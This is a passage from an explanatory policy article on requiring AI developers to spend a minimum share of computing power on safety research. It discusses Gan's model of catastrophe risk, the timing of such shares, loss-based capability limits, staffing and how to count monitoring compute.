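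The better choice therefore depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. If they could quickly use nearly all of them, delay would be expensive, and the compute should come from customers' share. If they could not use more than their original 45%, it should come from capability research, as in the third row of the table. In Gan's baseline, the better choice changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute.

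The answer also depends on how much of its compute a developer already uses for capability research. A developer that uses most of its chips for this research loses little time if it gives up a few. In the model, once research takes more than 64% of compute, the extra compute for safety should come from research, however much customers could use. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, but it includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research alone may be lower. Gan cites estimates that research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so a rule that suited OpenAI one year might not have suited it the next.

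Anthropic's figures also suggest that customers would find it hard to give up the compute. In Gan's baseline, moving 9.8 percentage points of compute from customers to safety takes about 22% of the customers' share. At a company where paying customers have at most 27% of compute, the same move would take more than a third of their share. Many of Anthropic's customers already complain of shortages.

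The timing of the share matters almost as much as its size. The last rule in the table takes the same total value from customers as the second, but it starts with a high safety share and lowers it later, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by another 6.7 percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less from giving up compute early on, because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. A law that fixed one percentage for the whole period would miss this gain, and one that rose from 5% to 25% would do the reverse of the last rule by giving safety its smallest share first.

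AI Futures Project prefers later restraint because, it argues, fixed compute shares slow progress mostly at lower levels of capability, even though more capable AI is more dangerous and could also help more with safety research. In Gan's model, waiting could be better than starting early only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled during the 18 months, and nobody knows whether it would. A gradual start also gives regulators time to learn how to check the figures, a benefit Gan's model leaves out.

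The model's regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its chips and can enforce any split. The regulator also caps capability research at 50%, so the results reflect control over the whole budget, not just a safety minimum. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, and leaves out prices, revenue and competitors' reactions. The catastrophe figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% at the start, the early-safety rule would lower it to about 14%.

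The most important assumption is that safety research works well. If it were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe would start at 97.9%, and a safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to 96.8%. A compute minimum would then require a lot of work for almost no benefit.

Gan also tested a case in which each hour of safety research advances capability as much as 12 minutes of capability research. In ten versions of the model without this effect, a regulator who fixed the shares in advance did almost as well as one who knew exactly how productive safety research was. With the effect, the chance of catastrophe was up to 5.9 percentage points higher under the fixed shares than under a better-informed regulator. The better-informed regulator would have required more safety research, because the overlap with capability research meant that extra safety work delayed better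 models less. Auditors who can measure this overlap would therefore be useful even if they cannot classify every project correctly.

### Does a share of compute produce safety?

A compute minimum requires a developer to use chips but not to discover anything, so a developer could meet it by running one enormous experiment of little value. A revenue minimum has the same weakness, as Brazil's electricity programme showed, and better accounting does not remove it.

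The rule could take results into account by using measures of capability. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published how their models had improved on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. A model that gives the correct token a higher probability has a lower loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models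 learn to solve science problems and write code.

Loss measures a model's capability, not its safety, so a regulator could use it to decide when to raise the safety minimum but not to judge whether the research had succeeded. Gan suggests measuring how much a piece of safety work lowers the assessed risk. That is closer to what the public wants, but experts who cannot agree on the risk will not agree on the reduction either. For now, a regulator would probably have to judge samples of finished projects, as ANEEL does in Brazil, but faster.

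Another objection is that the same amount of compute achieves more over time. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic has recently been improving at about twice its earlier rate, and AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so a rule that limited the growth of compute would have missed this acceleration.

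A percentage works better than a fixed number of chip-hours when efficiency improves, because both safety and capability research can benefit, though perhaps not equally. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 10% for safety, and better AI tools make each hour of capability work twice as productive but each hour of safety work only 1.5 times as productive. Safety research then produces 15% as much as capability research instead of 20%. To restore the 20% ratio, the safety share would have to rise from 10% to 13.3% of compute. Capability research may well gain more, since a program can check whether a model solved a programming task but cannot easily check whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. The law would therefore need to let the regulator revise the percentage.

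A developer may also lack the people or ideas to use the compute well. If Anthropic's safety compute was worth $390 million in the first half of 2026, which is close to the maximum consistent with its figures, a 25% minimum would have required almost six times that amount. More AI agents could run the experiments, but METR found that AI was still mainly assisting researchers and could not yet independently make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. People would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. A compute minimum would not fund those people, so a developer could meet it while cutting its safety staff.

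Brazil's electricity companies could leave unspent research money in their accounts, but a developer cannot save computing time, because an hour a chip spends idle is lost. The law could let the developer make up a shortfall the following year, but the chips needed for the same work usually become cheaper, so a developer would gain by waiting. The regulator could prevent this by adding interest to the hours owed. It could also require the developer to offer unused time to universities and non-profits, although they would need staff and access to suitable models to use it.

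Monitoring could use much more compute without many more researchers. A developer can have one model check everything another model does, and more thorough checking takes more compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, classifiers that watch for misuse take 4% of compute, as much as all research that does not advance capability. If the law counted both, the developer's safety share would double to 8% without any new research. Monitoring may prevent more harm this year than an experiment would, but it adds less to what developers know about controlling the next model. A law meant to increase that knowledge would need a separate minimum for research.
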